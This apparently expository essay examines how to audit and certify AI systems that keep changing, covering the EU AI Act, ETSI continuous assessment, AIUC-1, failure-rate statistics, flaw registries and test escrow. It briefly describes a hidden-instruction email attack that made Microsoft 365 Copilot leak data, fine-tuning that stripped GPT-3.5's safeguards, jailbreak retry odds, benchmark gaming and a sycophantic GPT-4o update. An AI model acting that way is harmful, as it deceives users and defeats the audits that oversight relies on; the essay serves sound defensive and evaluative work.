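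Suppose the maker of a hiring tool states in its documentation that it will retrain the tool every month and that accuracy will stay above 85%. A retrained version with 88% accuracy needs no new assessment. An unplanned replacement of the underlying language model requires a new assessment if the change affects compliance. If the maker starts selling the tool for choosing whom to dismiss, the tool needs a new assessment regardless of accuracy, because its purpose has changed.

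The Act does not define how wide the planned range may be. The documentation must contain a "detailed description" of the changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant, but a provider could promise accuracy "between 70% and 99%" and cover almost any change. The Act also leaves unclear what it means to "affect" compliance. If only a loss of compliance counts, a new version that passes the provider's own tests never needs a reassessment, whereas nearly every unplanned retraining needs one if any effect on the evidence counts. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and providers most need those guidelines to answer these two questions.

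The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a clearer threshold for general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An auditor can check that easily, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. In 2023, researchers spent less than 20 cents to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples.

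A system can also change without any action by its provider. Khan and Saeed point out that a medical product built on another company's model may behave differently after that company retrains the model. The Act requires the model's supplier to give the product's maker the documentation it needs, but the maker may have no practical way to enforce this against a foreign supplier. Khan and Saeed recommend making the documents a condition of the purchase contract. The contract could usefully also require the supplier to keep the old model available for a fixed period, since documentation alone would not restore the product's earlier behavior.

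### Continuous measurement

Repeating a full assessment for every change would be slow, so the European standards body ETSI has specified a way to measure compliance continuously. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a cycle with these phases:

1. **Scoping (A0).** The provider collects the laws, standards, contracts and policies that apply to the system and combines them into one document. Where they conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy.
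2. **Operationalisation (A1).** The provider turns each requirement into a metric with a unit, a threshold and a testing frequency, and justifies the threshold. The result is a machine-readable file that also configures the testing software.
3. **Evidence (A2).** The software collects logs, model parameters and samples of output. It does so on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and after warning signs such as a fall in performance.
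4. **Analysis (A3).** The software compares the measurements with the thresholds.
5. **Reporting (A4).** It produces a report that links each result to the requirement and the evidence.
6. **Follow-up (A5).** The provider fixes what failed, and the next round of measurement shows whether the fix worked.

If a result misses its threshold, the provider or certifier must revoke or adjust the system's conformity status. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", in which a certification body's computers process the evidence as it arrives and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider is then liable for the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly.

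ETSI illustrates the cycle with an assistant that summarises customer support tickets. The assistant is required to keep readable personal data out of its answers and logs. However, the metric allows personal data in up to 0.5% of them, because detection tools raise false alarms and the fictional engineering team judged that level acceptable. In the sample report, the system passes with a measured rate of 0.3%.

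The example does not give the number of outputs tested. If the software checked 1,000 outputs and found three with personal data, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 0.9%, so the true rate could easily exceed the 0.5% limit. If it found the same percentage in 5,000 outputs, the upper end of the interval would fall just below the limit. ETSI requires providers to identify sources of uncertainty and recommends measuring them, but its own example reports only a percentage.

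A second example concerns software that forecasts sales for an online shop. Its forecasts become unreliable if customers start buying different things, so the provider compares current sales with the training data using the population stability index:

PSI = sum of (current share − old share) × ln(current share / old share).

Suppose clothing made up half of sales in the training data and now makes up three quarters. Then

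PSI = 0.25 × ln(0.75/0.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.27.

That is also the value in ETSI's example, where the limit is 0.20. The forecaster becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" after three days above the limit, and the provider has until August 15, eight days after the report, to retrain it. Waiting three days keeps a system near the limit from gaining and losing its status every morning, but three days would be too long for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

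In Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, Jürgen Großmann, who chairs ETSI's working group on AI, says that the method connects legal obligations to real systems. How well it does this depends on the choice of metrics. The provider leads that choice, and an outside auditor may verify or formally accept it. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors define the measurements instead of checking the ones a company prefers. That is safer when the company could otherwise pick a metric that makes its system look good over one that reveals its problems.

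The method records changes well because every document has a version and each stored result points to the measurement file that produced it. In the example, though, the ticket assistant's evidence lasts only 180 days, and a claim under the EU's product liability rules can arrive years later. ETSI also sets no transition period for systems that passed before a requirement changed. A certifier would have to add one, or many systems could lose their certificates as soon as a threshold is tightened.

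### AIUC-1 and its quarterly revisions

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which an agent is tricked into following instructions hidden in outside text.

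According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps close them. It then runs realistic adversarial tests on the agent, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman was the first firm authorised as an auditor, and it sells these audits.

According to Fieldguide, a vendor whose product has the certificate, AIUC revises the standard every quarter, the vendor's agent goes through technical tests every quarter, and the vendor must recertify every year. A vendor that certifies in January could see three new editions before its next full audit. If its agent passes a test in July, a buyer needs to know whether the test followed the January edition or the July one. Passing the January edition would show that the agent still does what the vendor promised, while passing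 the July edition would show that it can withstand newly discovered attacks.

Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system to submit. For example, a company could certify an agent that only answers questions about invoices while selling another that can pay them.

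Zeltser is more worried about incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers were the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if they certified dangerous agents, because they would have to pay the insurance claims. This is a real incentive, but only to prevent insured losses. AIUC would not pay for harm to people who never claim, or for damage above the policy limit.

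In October 2026, AIUC announced a joint assurance certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' association (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the widely used report on a company's security controls, so it could supply some of the outside authority that AIUC-1 has lacked. The review's independence will depend on who runs the tests and who can overrule AIUC.

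A standing board is another way to keep a standard current. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed audit standard for AI would be inadequate within a year. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which in under a year gained a new underlying model, then the ability to read images, then an image generator. The proposed board would keep revising audit methods and would consult both the makers of AI and the people affected by it. It would have less reason to make the test easy than a company that sells certificates. It would still have to number its editions and give notice of changes, and because of the consultation, it would update the standard less often than once a quarter.

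### How much an audit can assure

Two audits of the same model against the same edition of a standard can justify very different degrees of confidence if one auditor saw only what the company chose to show. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors need more access to non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and a move to level 2 soon for the most advanced developers, but judge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

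The assurance levels grade the evidence, not the product. A dangerous model could have a level 2 audit that correctly describes its dangers while a safe one has only a level 1 audit. A certificate should therefore list the assurance level beside the version numbers. Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposal would also reveal when a certificate is based on weak evidence.

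### What a second auditor needs

In the formula from the first section, a verdict depends on the versions of the rule, the product and the test, and on the evidence. For an AI system, the product and the test each have several parts that can change separately.

| Part | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The dated version, and a hash if the auditor has the files | A general name such as "latest" may point to a new model next week |
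| System prompt | The full text of the operator's standing instructions | One added sentence can change what the model refuses |
| Filters | The version and settings of each program that screens questions or answers | The model may be unsafe without them |
| Tools | Their permissions, and copies of what they returned | A web search gives different pages tomorrow |
| Test set | Every question, with a hash of the file | Easier questions produce fewer failures |
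| Grader | The instructions, the model or people who graded, and their error rate | A new grader can turn a pass into a fail |
| Sampling settings | The randomness setting, length limit and number of attempts | The same question can get a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time |

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes storing much of this in a form that software can check. Each safety claim would list the property, metric, result and test conditions, along with a hash of the exact model tested and a link to the logs. If an engineer swaps the model, the hash no longer matches and the software can block the release until somebody repeats the test.

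Combining such claims is harder. Zhao gives the example of two image classifiers that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests using the lower score as a cautious estimate for the pair. But the pair's true score can be lower. Suppose each score is the share of attacked images that the model classifies correctly, and the system answers only when both models agree. Both models might be right on as few as 40% of the images, since 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. An auditor therefore has to test the combined system to know how safe it is.

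An AI system may answer the same question differently even when every part of it is fixed. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero, and got 80 different answers. They differed because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, which slightly altered the arithmetic. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. Few commercial services offer such software, so a second auditor should expect to reproduce the first auditor's failure rate but not each answer.

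### Models that change under the same name

An outside auditor often has to trust the provider's label for a model, which can be wrong. In 2024 the Stanford researchers Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the models Meta had released. The outputs of 11 services differed statistically from the originals. Some services may have compressed the model to save money, which can be harmless, but customers who relied on a test of the original model were using a different version.

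Providers also make mistakes. In August 2025 an error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The model's name and version did not change. Anthropic published an explanation in September, but an auditor who tested the model on August 31 could not have known why the results were poor.

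Some changes are deliberate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and found that it had become so flattering that it endorsed users' bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. Developers who pay for direct access can often choose a dated snapshot instead, and a certificate should cover only a snapshot of this kind.

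Snapshots don't last long either. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which gives customers time to prepare but doesn't help an auditor who wants to repeat a test three years later. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the filters and software that ran with those models, and letting auditors use them all, would solve most of the problem. Running an old model occasionally for an auditor is much cheaper than keeping it on sale.

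A small routine test can detect many unannounced changes. The auditor sends the system the same few hundred questions every day and looks for a shift in the answers. The test won't identify the cause, and it will miss changes that affect only other kinds of question, but it shows when a full retest is due.

### Six failures or fourteen

Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to give a dangerous answer to at most 1% of attacks. One auditor runs 1,000 attacks, counts six dangerous answers, and passes the chatbot. Another repeats the test with the same snapshot and settings, counts 14, and fails it, though both may have run the test correctly.

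A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of failures and n the number of attacks, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For six failures this gives about 0.3% to 1.3%, and for 14 failures about 0.8% to 2.3%. Both intervals include 1%, so neither run settles whether the chatbot complies. If its true failure rate were exactly 1%, a run would produce six or fewer failures about 13% of the time, and 14 or more about as often. The two runs together had 20 failures in 2,000, or 1.0%, with an interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

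The rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the maker must prove that the rate is below 1%, the whole interval must lie below the limit, and with 1,000 attacks the chatbot can fail at most three times. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.6% would comply with the rule but pass this test only about 15% of the time. With 10,000 attacks it could fail up to 80 times, and the same chatbot would pass more than 99% of the time. If instead the regulator must prove a breach, neither of the original runs would justify a fine. It makes sense to require proof from the maker for a certificate, which is a claim of safety, and from the regulator for a penalty.

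These figures assume that the attacks are independent. Testers often write 50 variations of one idea, and a chatbot that resists the first is likely to resist the rest. If m is the number of variations of each idea and r the correlation between their results, the test is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent attacks. For 1,000 attacks made from 20 ideas, with a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170. Adding variations is cheap, but a tester would learn more from new ideas.

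Graders also make mistakes. Imagine a grading model that misses a fifth of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. For a chatbot that really fails 0.6% of the time, the measured rate would be

0.8 × 0.6% + 0.5% × 99.4% ≈ 0.98%,

and half of the recorded failures would be false alarms. People should check every recorded failure and a sample of the passes before anyone loses a certificate.

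Testing of this kind can't show that very rare disasters are rare enough. After n tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million failure-free tests that are representative of real use. For harms that must be this rare, an auditor has to look at other evidence, such as whether the model is capable of the harm at all and whether several separate safeguards would all have to fail before it occurred.

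### Listing AI failures like software flaws

A public list of known AI failures, with a number for each and a deadline for makers to fix it, would help regulators. The CVE programme already provides part of this by numbering flaws in AI products when they resemble ordinary software flaws. CVE-2025-32711, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

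The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. MITRE ATLAS and the lists published by OWASP, a software security organisation, classify methods of attack, and AIUC-1 matches its controls to these classifications. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, and a centre to pass reports to every developer affected. Sharing reports matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

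A failure in a model is difficult to list the way CISA lists software flaws. A software flaw is usually present in one version and gone in the next. But a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, may work 30% of the time before the developer retrains the model and 2% of the time afterward. Whether that counts as fixed depends on how often an attacker can try. If the attempts are independent, retraining lowers the chance of at least one success in ten tries from about 97% (1 − 0.7^10) to about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). An attacker who tries 100 times against the retrained model still has about an 87% chance.

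It is also hard to tell whether two failures are distinct. A user can reword a jailbreak in thousands of ways, so a list that numbered each wording separately would soon be enormous. A developer could block every listed wording without fixing the underlying weakness, and the product would comply with the list but still be easy to trick.

An entry should therefore describe a family of attacks, such as "instructions hidden in a web page that change medical advice", and a way to generate new examples. It should list the success rate on each model snapshot tested, the number of attempts, the settings and the date. Makers would have to bring the rate below a stated limit by the deadline, and the entry would specify how many attempts the retest must include. An entry would thus be more like a small test standard than a CVE record, so the list would grow slowly. For flaws in the surrounding software,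 like Copilot's, the existing CVE list works well enough, and a second list would only cause confusion.

Attackers can use a working jailbreak as soon as it is published, but developers need time to retrain their models. The list's maintainer could therefore notify developers privately and publish the examples after the deadline for developers to act, as security researchers commonly do with software. Each developer's duty to act should then begin on the day it receives the private notice, and the maintainer should record that date.

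### Secret tests and escrow

If developers know the questions in a safety test, they can train a model to pass it without making the model safer. Accidental exposure to the questions can also inflate scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. Most of the leading models did about as well on both.

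Keeping test questions secret prevents gaming, but a company that fails can't check whether the questions were fair, and an independent researcher can't repeat the result. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be reproducible and the criteria protected against gaming. An auditor can't fully achieve both for the test questions at the same time.

As with the US government's tests, the rule itself can be public. A regulator can publish the kinds of request a chatbot must refuse, the limit on failures, the grading instructions and some sample questions, as an examination board publishes a syllabus and past papers.

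Test questions are hard to keep secret. When an auditor tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer from storing them, but the auditor can't easily check. It is safer to run the test on computers that neither side fully controls, or to replace each question once a developer has seen it. Frequent replacement raises the cost and makes scores harder to compare over time.

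Escrow lets auditors repeat a test later. On the day of the test, the auditor deposits the questions, the answers and the grader with a neutral third party and publishes a hash of the package. If the company disputes the result, a second auditor approved by both sides can open the package, confirm that the hash matches and rerun the test. Once the questions are retired, the third party publishes them so that anyone can examine whether they were reasonable.

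If a quarter of the questions were replaced every three months, each question would be used for a year before its release. Consecutive tests would share three quarters of their questions, so an auditor could tell a worse model from a harder test by comparing results on those questions. A model secretly trained on the old questions would probably score noticeably better on them than on the new ones.

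Some questions should never become public, such as those that contain real details about making a pathogen more dangerous. For these, the third party could let approved inspectors read the package on its premises and publish only their findings. The escrow agreement also has to cover the model, because if the company deletes the snapshot after failing the test, the second auditor can't repeat the test even with the original questions.
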